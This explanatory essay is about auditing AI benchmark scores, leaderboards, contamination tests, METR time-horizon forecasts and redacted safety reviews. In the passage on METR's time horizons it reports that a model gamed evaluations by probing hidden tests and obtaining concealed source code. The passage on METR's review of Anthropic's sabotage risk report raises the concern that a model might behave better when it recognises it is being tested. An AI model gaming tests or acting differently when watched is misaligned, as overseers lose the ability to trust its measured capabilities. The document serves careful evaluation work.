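The most direct way to check a benchmark score independently is to run the same test again. In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved over 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems on which no other model had passed 2%. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company got this result internally with "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation on each problem. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* reports that Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, tested the released version of o3 in April 2025 and found a score of around 10%.

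GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) reports that Epoch AI suggested several innocent explanations. OpenAI might have used better scaffolding or more computation, and the two organisations had used different releases of the benchmark. The model had also changed. Dataconomy describes the public o3 as tuned for chat and product use, with less computation than the version OpenAI tested in December.

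Some of these explanations can be checked with arithmetic. Epoch AI reported that the older set had 180 problems and the newer one 290. With scores of 25% and 10% on sets of those sizes, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points, so it can't explain the 15-point gap. If the newer set includes the older one, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap either. A score of 10% on the newer set means o3 solved about 29 problems. Even if all 29 were in the older set, o3 would have scored only 16% on that set.

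The remaining possible explanations for the gap are more computation, better scaffolding and a different model. OpenAI's December results suggest that computation explains much of it, because they also included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's. The 25% figure was therefore probably true of the system OpenAI had tested, but it misled anyone who took it as a prediction of how the released product would perform. Epoch AI's test measured only the released product, and nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the December version, so a reviewer should call the 25% "unconfirmed" rather than "false".

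OpenAI's undisclosed ties to the benchmark made the dispute worse. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, owned them, and had access to the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to a 50-problem set that was still being finalised. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but received permission only shortly before the o3 announcement, and even then it did not say who owned the problems. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems hadn't known about the arrangement, although the contract had allowed Epoch AI to tell them that an AI company was the sponsor.

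OpenAI had access to the solutions, but that doesn't show it trained o3 on them. The released model's score of 10% is evidence against it, since a model that had memorised the answers should have solved far more. The 50 reserved problems allow a better test, because a model trained on the solutions to the other problems should do noticeably worse on these. However, a score of 10% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 8 points, so the test would reveal only a large advantage from such training.

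Even a confirmed score may be hard to interpret when the questions are secret, because readers can't check how difficult the solved problems were. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* points out that a rise from 30% to 60% could mean that a model had become much better at research mathematics, or only that it had solved more of the problems that were unexpectedly simple.

A reviewer who plans a rerun should write down the model version, question set, scaffolding, amount of computation and number of attempts used to produce the original score. If any of these are unknown, the reviewer should vary the unknown ones one at a time where possible.

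### Results that nobody publishes

Rerunning the evaluation can confirm a published score but can't show how many other scores the developer left out. If a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result, the published numbers can all be accurate and still give a wrong impression overall.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* on Chatbot Arena, a website where users give a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 14 points should win about 52%.

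Between January and March 2025, the researchers sampled 5,864 contests and asked the anonymous models who had made them. They counted 27 private variants from Meta before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for models that process images brought Meta's total to 43. A model's account of its own origin isn't fully reliable, and several experimental models run by the site itself identified themselves as ChatGPT. But Arena, the organisation behind the site, did not dispute Meta's total when it replied to the paper. It also said that it published scores only for publicly available models, so the other variants' scores stayed private.

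Choosing the best of several variants inflates a score even if they are all equally good, because the one with the highest score is probably the one that had the best luck. For two evenly matched models, the standard error of a score is approximately

standard error = 347 / √(number of votes)

At 3,000 votes, the standard error is 6.3 points. To get the expected inflation, multiply the standard error by the average value of the largest of n random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, where n is the number of variants.

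| Equal variants tested | Factor | Expected inflation at 3,000 votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 points for 50 variants using a common approximation, √(2 ln N), which is too high for so few variants. Arena estimated about 11 points. Allowing for that error, the two estimates for equal variants roughly agree, and the effect is modest.

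*The Leaderboard Illusion* and *Feedback on Figure 7* disagree mainly about variants that differ in quality. A summary in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. Both figures come from simulations and depend on how much the variants' true scores differ. A gain of 100 points from 10 variants would require a standard deviation of about 65 points, and a gain of 50 from 20 would require about 27. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, the site's operators objected that the simulation's result depended entirely on the spread chosen. They also argued that finding a developer's best model is part of a benchmark's purpose and should not count as bias.

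We can calculate both the gain and the bias for one example in the paper, which has 50 variants whose true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. At 3,000 votes, the winner's score should be about 47 points above the average variant's, of which about 43 would reflect a better variant and 4 would be luck. Arena is therefore right that most of the gain is real, at least in the sense that its voters prefer the winning variant. But a developer who can test 50 variants still has an advantage over one who can test only one, and the variant voters like best may not be the best at other work.

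Arena also said that new votes soon remove the bias. It promised that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. If the site pools those votes with the original 3,000, the inflation for 50 equal variants falls only from 14 points to about 9, and reducing it to 1.4 would take 27,000 new votes. Counting only votes cast after the developer had chosen its variant would remove the bias immediately.

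The researchers also submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the margins of error overlapped. They did, but this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer that can choose between such scores will choose the higher one. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard. Arena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

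Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, thought Arena's initial response avoided the most interesting point, which was that letting companies publish only their highest score encourages them to game the system. He added that the practice hides how well they are doing at building useful models. Singh and colleagues recommended publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to, for example, three private variants at a time.

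The same calculation applies to ordinary benchmarks. If the developer of the software repair model tested 10 equally good variants on the 250 tasks and published the best score, luck could account for up to about 4 points of the 72.4%. A reviewer should ask how many variants and runs the developer tested, and can look for missing results, such as a benchmark that a company reported for its previous three models but not for its latest. A fresh run of the chosen variant helps because the same luck is unlikely to recur.

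### Has the model seen the questions?

A model may also do well because the questions were in its training data. Outsiders usually can't search that data, but they can sometimes test the model for signs that it was trained on the questions.

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister et al., 2023) presents a test for whether a model was trained on a benchmark, based on the order of the questions. A public benchmark is normally a file with its questions in a fixed order. If that order is random, a model that has never seen the file should assign it no higher probability than any other order. A model trained on the file may have learned which question follows which, and will then assign a higher probability to the published order.

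In the simplest version, the reviewer joins all the questions into one long text, asks the model how probable it finds that text, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing such a strong preference for the published order by chance:

p = (shuffled orders at least as probable as the published one + 1) / (shuffled orders tried + 1)

If 4 out of 999 shuffled orders are at least as probable as the published one, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. Reaching very small p-values this way would require a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also split the file into about 50 pieces, compared the probability of each piece's published order with the average for its shuffled versions, and tested whether the published order was more probable overall.

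The reviewer needs the probability that the model assigns to any text the reviewer chooses, but not the model's weights or training data. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. The reviewer also needs the benchmark file in its published order, so the test can't be used on a benchmark that the developer has kept private.

To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a small model on data in which they had planted test sets of about 500 to 1,500 questions. The test easily detected every set included at least 10 times, but missed all three included once. In a further experiment, it became reliable at about four copies. It works only for verbatim copies, so it would miss reworded questions, or the textbook from which the benchmark's makers had taken the originals. When the researchers tried it on five public models and eight benchmarks, they found little evidence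 of contamination. One result had a p-value of 0.001, but they treated it cautiously because they had run dozens of tests.

The test can give a false positive if the published order isn't random. When a file groups similar questions together, each one makes the next easier to predict, so even a model that wasn't trained on the file may assign the published order a higher probability. The usual safeguard is to run the test on a model that almost certainly wasn't trained on the benchmark.

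*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (Xu, Wu and Ryu, 2026) shows why claims should be tested against independent evidence. On PathVQA, a benchmark of pathology images, the general-purpose model LLaVA-OneVision strongly preferred the published order of the questions (p = 0.002), but so did BLIP-2, an older model with no known medical training (p = 0.0016). The benchmark's makers had grouped the questions by source image, which probably explains both results.

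On another benchmark, OmniMedVQA, all five models under investigation preferred the published order, with p-values from 0.0001 to 0.0028, while BLIP-2 did not. Xu and colleagues considered this their best evidence that the test works on medical benchmarks. However, BLIP-2 was their only comparison model for OmniMedVQA, and a single clean comparison does not rule out a false alarm. On PathVQA they had also used InstructBLIP, which showed no preference, and if they had relied on it alone, they would have missed the false alarm that BLIP-2 revealed. The public copy of OmniMedVQA is also labelled as training data, so a developer who trained on it may have done nothing wrong.

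Two other methods did worse. Both looked for questions that were suspiciously easy for one model compared with others, and both gave BLIP-2 nearly the same result as models with medical training. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) describes the underlying problem, which is that a text can be easy for a model either because it was in the training data or because it is simply an easy text. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten detection methods, not including the order test, also became much less reliable on reasoning models.

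A negative result therefore doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the benchmark, and a reviewer can rely on a positive one only after testing several comparison models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that auditors record what they tested for, what access they had, how they checked for false positives, and how much time separated the benchmark's release from the end of the model's training data. The dates alone can settle the question, because a model can't have trained on questions written after its training data ends.

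When a model provides no probabilities, the reviewer can search public web text for the questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) cuts each question into overlapping 50-character pieces and labels the question "dirty" if at least 80% of the pieces appear in the text. A "dirty" label shows that a developer could have collected the question from the web, but not that it did.

No test of the training data will detect answers that a model finds online during an evaluation. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which an AI agent finds a benchmark's questions and answers this way. A reviewer can rule this out only by learning that the agent had no web access or by reading the logs of what it looked up. Keeping the questions sealed avoids the problem, as long as nobody leaks them.

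## Auditing a forecast whose inputs cannot be seen

Until a forecast's date arrives, a reviewer cannot compare it with the outcome and can only examine how the forecaster got from the inputs to the conclusion. The reviewer can ask four questions, and only the one about whether the inputs are supported requires the underlying data.

| Question | What the reviewer needs | In the invented revenue forecast |
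|---|---|---|
| Is the arithmetic right? | The published inputs and the formula | Does $10 billion growing at 60% a year pass $40 billion in three years? |
| Does the code do what the text says? | The code and the written description | Does the spreadsheet compound yearly growth, as the analyst wrote? |
| Do the inputs have support? | The underlying data, or independent evidence | Did the company really grow by 60%? |
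| Does the conclusion survive other inputs? | The formula and a range of reasonable values | How far can growth fall before the forecast fails? |

A forecaster with confidential data can still publish the code, which outsiders can run on made-up numbers. If the code is unavailable too, a reviewer can rebuild the calculation from the written description and see whether it gives the published result. A sound calculation doesn't make up for bad inputs, since flawless code will turn an invented growth rate into a precise revenue figure.

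### What accountants promise about a forecast

Accountants have long reviewed predictions without knowing whether they would come true. The international standard for this work is ISAE 3400, *The Examination of Prospective Financial Information*. It distinguishes forecasts, which are based on what a company's managers expect, from projections, which are based at least partly on hypothetical assumptions, such as the company opening 50 shops.

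Under the standard, the accountant tests whether the managers' assumptions are reasonable, whether they calculated the figures correctly from those assumptions, whether they disclosed the important ones, and whether they used the same accounting methods as in the company's past accounts. The accountant concentrates on the assumptions that affect the result most.

The conclusion is deliberately limited. The accountant can give a positive opinion that the managers prepared the figures properly from their assumptions, but says only that nothing came to light to suggest the assumptions were an unreasonable basis for the forecast. The accountant gives no assurance that the company will achieve the figures, and warns that actual results will probably differ.

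An outside reviewer can divide the work the same way but can't offer the same assurance, because the reviewer, unlike the accountant, hasn't questioned the managers or seen their records. The distinction between forecasts and projections is also useful for AI scenarios, which readers often mistake for predictions of a particular date.

### METR's time horizon

Many forecasts of AI progress start from a measurement called the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks on which the model should succeed half the time. It measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the model can work alone. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

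METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs each model six times on every task and fits a curve, which we can write as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, if h is 16 hours and b is 1, the model has a 20% chance of completing a 64-hour task. It has an 80% chance on a 4-hour task, so its 80% horizon is 4 hours.

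Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the simplest forecast is

months to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when AI will be able to do tasks of 2,000 hours, about a working year. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, which would take 28 months if each doubling takes four months and 49 months if each takes seven.

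Both rates have some support. METR originally estimated a doubling time of seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's early 2026 update, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months, but predicted that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027.

### Finding the break-even value

The date also depends on the starting horizon, which is hard to measure for the best models. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. If the horizon doubles every four months, the model's successors would reach 2,000 hours in 32 months from the bottom of that interval and 21 months from the top. If it doubles every seven months, they would take 55 and 36 months.

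The starting horizon may also be out of date, because developers have models they haven't released. If a developer had an unreleased model with a 64-hour horizon, the target would be two doublings closer than it is from 16 hours. The forecast date would then be 8 months earlier at the faster rate or 14 months earlier at the slower one.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the forecaster says that AI will reach 2,000 hours by the start of 2029, about 32 months after May 2026. Going from 16 hours to 2,000 takes about seven doublings, so the forecast comes true only if the doubling time is at most about 4.6 months (32 / 7). It would come true with a doubling time of four months but not with one of seven.

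The reviewer can also calculate the break-even starting horizon, which is the shortest one at which the forecast still holds. If the horizon doubles every four months, there is time for eight doublings, so any starting horizon above 7.8 hours is enough, and METR's whole interval is above that. If it doubles every seven months, the starting horizon must be at least 84 hours, which is above METR's whole interval and above the undisclosed model's 64 hours. The reviewer should therefore spend the available time on the growth rate, even though the starting horizon is the more obvious gap.

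### Newer measurements and larger uncertainties

Later measurements have not made the starting horizon much clearer. METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. Only 31 of the suite's 228 tasks take people eight hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates.

In June, METR (2026) reported that its time-horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model exploited the test. According to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, Sol sometimes made intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were, and once it got hold of concealed source code that gave clues to the right answer. If such runs count as failures, as they normally do at METR, the time horizon is 11.3 hours.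 Counting them as successes puts the estimate above the range METR considers reliable.

In November, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks and found that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models remained weaker at work requiring judgment. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. A forecaster who treats a 2,000-hour horizon as the point at which AI can take over research assumes that this gap will close too.

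METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can test some of its choices. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts. The check did not test for this bias, and doing so would require data METR had not released.

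*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are barely harder for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A growth rate measured while models were progressing through that easier range would overstate how fast their time horizons grow afterwards.

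The largest adjustment comes from comparing benchmark tasks with ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used figures that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Outsiders can't see the records behind the companies' figures either, which is a weakness of the comparison.

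Converting each uncertainty into doublings puts them all on the same scale:

| Source of uncertainty | Size | Doublings | Shift at 4 months each | Shift at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 | Up to 20% | 0.3 | 1 month | 2 months |
| Systematic error in human times | Factor of 2.3 | 1.2 | 5 months | 8 months |
| Undisclosed model at 64 hours instead of 16 | Factor of 4 | 2 | 8 months | 14 months |
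| Interval for Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 months | 19 months |
| Benchmark tasks compared with company work | Factor of 33 to 41 | 5.0 to 5.4 | 20 to 21 months | 35 to 38 months |

The mistake in the first row affected recent models most. METR (2026) described it in a post about how sensitive its results had become to choices in the analysis. This mistake is the least important item in the table and the only one that anyone has fully resolved.

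### The AI 2027 dispute

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. Many readers mistook this story, which accountants would call a projection, for a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for artificial general intelligence, and that their median dates were somewhat later.

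The scenario came with research supplements and simulation code. One supplement forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. Readers could see the written method, the code, the forecasters' estimates and the METR measurements they started from. Many of the estimates were the forecasters' own judgments and had no data behind them.

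The simpler of the supplement's two methods started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and a doubling time of 4.5 months, and extended the trend until it reached the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland set that horizon at ten years of human work, and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. The two values are more than six doublings apart, a bigger difference than any in the table above.

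In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique. It began with the growth curve. The forecasters gave a probability of about 40–45% to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The time needed for n doublings is then

months = 4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1

The total time for n doublings stays below 45 months however large n becomes, so the time horizon on this curve becomes infinite after 45 months, wherever it starts. Going from 15 minutes to a month and a half takes about ten doublings, or 29 months on this curve and 45 months with ordinary exponential growth. If AI could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks today, reaching a month and a half would take 46 doublings. That would take 17 years with ordinary growth, but still just under 45 months on this curve.

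A curve like this can be a reasonable approximation over a short period, as titotal acknowledged. But it makes the present state of AI nearly irrelevant to the predicted date. When one reader entered 15 nanoseconds as the starting value in the public code, the most likely date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

Next, titotal showed that the historical data did little to determine which curve was right. METR had measured only 11 models at the time. A fitted version of the superexponential curve and another accelerating curve, each with three adjustable numbers, matched those measurements almost equally well. The first predicted an infinite horizon by 2030, and the second predicted a horizon of a few months. titotal also drew six curves based on different arguments about which measurements to trust. Their dates for superhuman coding ranged from within a year to never, and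 titotal endorsed none of them. The six curves are a feasible set for the future, in the same sense as the possible scores on a developer's unpublished tasks.

Lifland and Kokotajlo thanked titotal, paid a $500 reward for the mistakes they accepted, and promised corrections. But they denied that the critique undermined their main conclusion that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. They defended superexponential growth because the step from 100-year tasks to 1,000-year tasks seems much easier than the step from one day to ten. They also argued that a forecast has to include important factors even when nobody has data on them, and that their model was still the least bad one available.

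The last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the best available model may still contain very little information about the date. But showing that a curve is arbitrary doesn't show that its date is too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo pointed out that, if the rest of their model was right, the chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 would still be above 10% even if inherent superexponential growth were ruled out.

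### What the open code revealed

Some of titotal's findings were possible only because the code was public. In the supplement's second and preferred method, the first step was to predict when AI would match the best humans on METR's RE-Bench research tasks. The text described fitting a curve to past scores, and the fit gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027. The simulation never used it. It took dates the forecasters had entered themselves, and Lifland's interval ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland said that the fit had informed these estimates. (titotal had first accused the write-up of leaving the entered dates out, then found them in one of its tables and apologised.)

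The code also showed that the case labelled "exponential" was not exponential, because the simulation added a speedup from AI helping with research. titotal checked that speedup by running it backwards, which implied that AI progress was about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress in algorithms, which is one part of AI progress, by 3–30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that they hadn't had time to examine this point in depth.

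The caption of a widely shared graph gave a 15% reduction for each doubling, but the model used 10%, and the model did not produce the curve. Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs and agreed that it was not representative.

Anyone could confirm these faults, and the forecasters could correct them without new evidence about AI. But code can't verify their judgments about whether a superhuman coder needs a horizon of a month and a half or ten years, how likely superexponential growth is, or how long it takes to get from good benchmark scores to useful work. A reviewer can ask for the reasons behind these judgments, vary the numbers and report how far the forecast date moves, but calling one of them wrong requires evidence that didn't exist in 2025.

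### How the forecast changed

The forecasters have revised their dates several times and have also changed what they are predicting. An "automated coder" is an AI so valuable that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A "superhuman AI researcher" is the equivalent for research staff.

| Revision | Milestone | Forecast | Main change |
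|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Superhuman coder | Medians of 2029 and 2030 from Lifland's two methods | Uncertainty about the growth curve |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Faster doubling and a lower threshold |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Slightly earlier | Coding speedup and revenue as new inputs |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

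The April revision mixed measurement with judgment. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5, based on METR's new measurements and their own analysis of them. Kokotajlo also cut the required 80% horizon from three years to one because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. Assuming simple exponential growth with a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months.

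By August, the forecasters had accepted much of the argument against relying on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. This measure is closer to what they want to predict, but it is harder for outsiders to check because the best evidence is inside the companies.

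METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI. The November revision by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), converted these figures into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. The arithmetic is plausible, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is 1.74. But METR would not have been surprised by any total acceleration from 1.3 to 3, and the same calculation turns that range into 1.2 to 2.4. Outsiders can't narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states.

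Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speedup of 1.7 or more by November below 4%. Such a surprise means that the model was wrong, the new estimate is wrong, or something unlikely happened. Lifland and colleagues mainly looked for faults in the model. They also reported several other extrapolations, most pointing to 2027 and one to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker support than it appears because the methods are not fully independent. For example, one filters the old model to match METR's estimate for Anthropic, and another extends Anthropic's chart of how much research work AI has automated.

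The group also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected that METR had studied only the automation of AI research. METR did not assess whether an AI that excels at AI research would soon excel at everything else, the point on which people with longer forecasts tend to disagree. This objection is good and would hold even if Anthropic had redacted nothing.

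### Scoring forecasts by their outcomes

Once a forecast's date has passed, anyone can score it without seeing its inputs. The reviewer needs only the original wording, the probability and the result.

A few results provide little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten events an 80% probability, and six happen. The expected number is eight, but a forecaster whose probabilities were exactly right would still get six or fewer about 12% of the time, so this is weak evidence of overconfidence. If 30 of 50 such events happen, the hit rate is still 60%, but the chance of doing that badly with correct probabilities is only about one in a thousand.

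This calculation assumes that the forecasts are independent, and forecasts about AI often aren't. If the 50 forecasts fell into ten groups of five, and all five in a group depended on the same event, 30 hits would amount to six out of ten, and the chance would be 12% again. A reviewer should count how many separate developments the forecasts depend on. The list must also include every forecast the person made, not just the ones they later chose to mention.

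Reviewers often compare forecasters by their Brier scores. The Brier score is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The forecaster with six hits out of ten scores 0.28, whereas someone who answered 50% every time would score 0.25. Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions, because a forecaster can get an excellent score by predicting things that are nearly certain.

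The outcome also has to be measurable. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR measured would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already considered the forecast much too conservative. METR had by then estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. Cotra's judgment seems fair given that pace, but the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval contains the whole range between Cotra's 20th and 80th percentiles, so a similarly uncertain measurement at the end of the year could not show whether the forecast had been too low, too high or correct. The forecaster and the reviewer should agree in advance whether to score the forecast against the published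 central estimate alone.

Long-range forecasts can be scored early if they include predictions for earlier years. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that quantitative measures had advanced at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario. More data later raised this to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would run from about December 2027 to the middle of 2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

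The forecasters graded their own work, and the grade depended on how they averaged the results. Averaging by category gave 58–66%, while treating every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They published both sets of figures and explained why they preferred the lower one, so readers can choose for themselves. The grades don't settle the dispute with titotal, because a forecast can be close to the truth even if its model is badly built.

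### Backtests and information from the future

Waiting for outcomes takes years, so forecasters often use a backtest, in which they apply a method to past questions as if they didn't know the answers. For example, extrapolating a seven-month doubling time from the start of 2024 would have led to a forecast that horizons would grow about elevenfold in two years. The tenfold yearly growth later reported implies a hundredfold increase over the same period. Because the method would have underestimated growth this much, its forecasts for the next two years should have wide margins of error.

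Backtests are misleading when information from after the forecast date leaks in. *Pitfalls in evaluating language model forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for AI models that make forecasts. As with benchmark questions, a model may have seen the answers in training or may find them online. Checking dates may not prevent this, because the stated end of a model's training data isn't always reliable and limiting a web search to older pages may not exclude later information. Publishers update pages without changing the date, and a search engine may rank an old article highly because of what happened later.

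The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose a researcher collects questions in 2026 and keeps only those that already have an answer. If one of them is whether something will happen before 2040, the answer must be yes, because a "no" could not be known until 2040. A model could score well by using this pattern, even with no information about the subject.

A small leak can change a comparison. If a model gets 70% of clean questions right, but has seen the answers to a fifth of the test and gets all of those right, it will score 76%. A reviewer without access to the training data can ask for separate scores on events from before and after the stated end of that data. A sharp drop suggests leakage, although the later questions may simply be harder. It is better to record the model's predictions before anyone knows the answers, which removes most of these problems but means waiting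 for the results.

An analyst's choice of method can also leak information into a backtest. An analyst who tries 20 growth curves on the past and presents the one that fits best has used the outcomes to choose the method, even if that curve uses only data from before the forecast date. The reviewer should ask how many methods the analyst tried and when the analyst settled on this one. A dated public record of the method, such as the code and the forecast published together, shows that the analyst had settled on it by that date, without revealing confidential inputs.

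## Reading redacted reports and reviews by people who saw the data

A company that won't publish its evidence can still show it to a reviewer, as Anthropic has done several times with METR. The public then gets the review, often with passages removed. How much to trust it depends on the reviewer's skill, what the company could remove, and whether readers would know that something had been removed.

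### Judging a single redaction

For each redaction, a reader needs to know what kind of information the publisher removed, what reason it gave, and whether any conclusion depends on the missing passage. The last of these matters most, and the reader can often check it by reading the argument as if the passage had never existed. The redaction is probably harmless if the conclusion still follows from the remaining text. If the argument is missing a step where the passage was removed, the conclusion depends on material that only the author has seen.

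A redaction can matter to one claim in a document without mattering to another. In the invented benchmark announcement, the blacked-out passage describes the tools the model could use. The score of 181 out of 250 doesn't depend on that passage, but the claim that the model can repair most software faults does. The model may have had a tool that pointed it to the faulty line of code, and ordinary users wouldn't have that tool.

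A short description of what was cut from a report is a better guide to its importance than the length of the cut, since a single missing number may be the threshold for the whole conclusion. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from the published version. The list included details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI. Sato added that none of this had affected METR's conclusions or tone. The list revealed nothing confidential, but readers could see that it didn't include any test scores.

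### Five redactions in a report on Claude Opus 4.6

METR judges a company's redactions by four criteria, which it applied in its March 2026 *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. The review examines Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to act on its own in ways that would contribute to a catastrophe. METR used the same criteria in 2025 when it reviewed a similar report on two earlier models.

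| Criterion | What METR asks | What METR found |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | What did the company remove, and how much? | Five passages, each marked with a footnote |
| Justification | Do the stated reasons fit the contents? | Broadly. Four footnotes cited intellectual property, although one of those passages contained none and was only commercially sensitive. The fifth cited public safety, to which METR would have added operational security |
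| Balance of interests | Do the company's legitimate interests outweigh the public's interest in transparency? | Yes, although Anthropic could have published part of one passage at little cost |
| Materiality | Do the redactions bear on the reviewer's disagreements with the report? | The redacted information had no large influence on METR's conclusions |

An outsider can apply only the first criterion with any confidence. Only someone who had read the redacted passages could have discovered that one of the four "intellectual property" redactions contained none.

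METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. Its two main objections to the argument were that the model might have recognised that it was being tested and behaved better as a result, and that Anthropic had little evidence, apart from a small staff survey, for an upper limit on what the model could do by itself. Publishing the five passages probably wouldn't have settled either objection, because most of the evidence METR wanted didn't exist.

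Some facts that affected METR's ratings came from Anthropic's private answers to more than two dozen questions, not from the redacted passages. For example, Anthropic had used an automated scan to look for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. METR originally rated the information about this scan as a significant issue. It lowered the issue to minor after Anthropic supplied more results and explained that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, but that people had checked whether those tasks looked more worrying than the rest.

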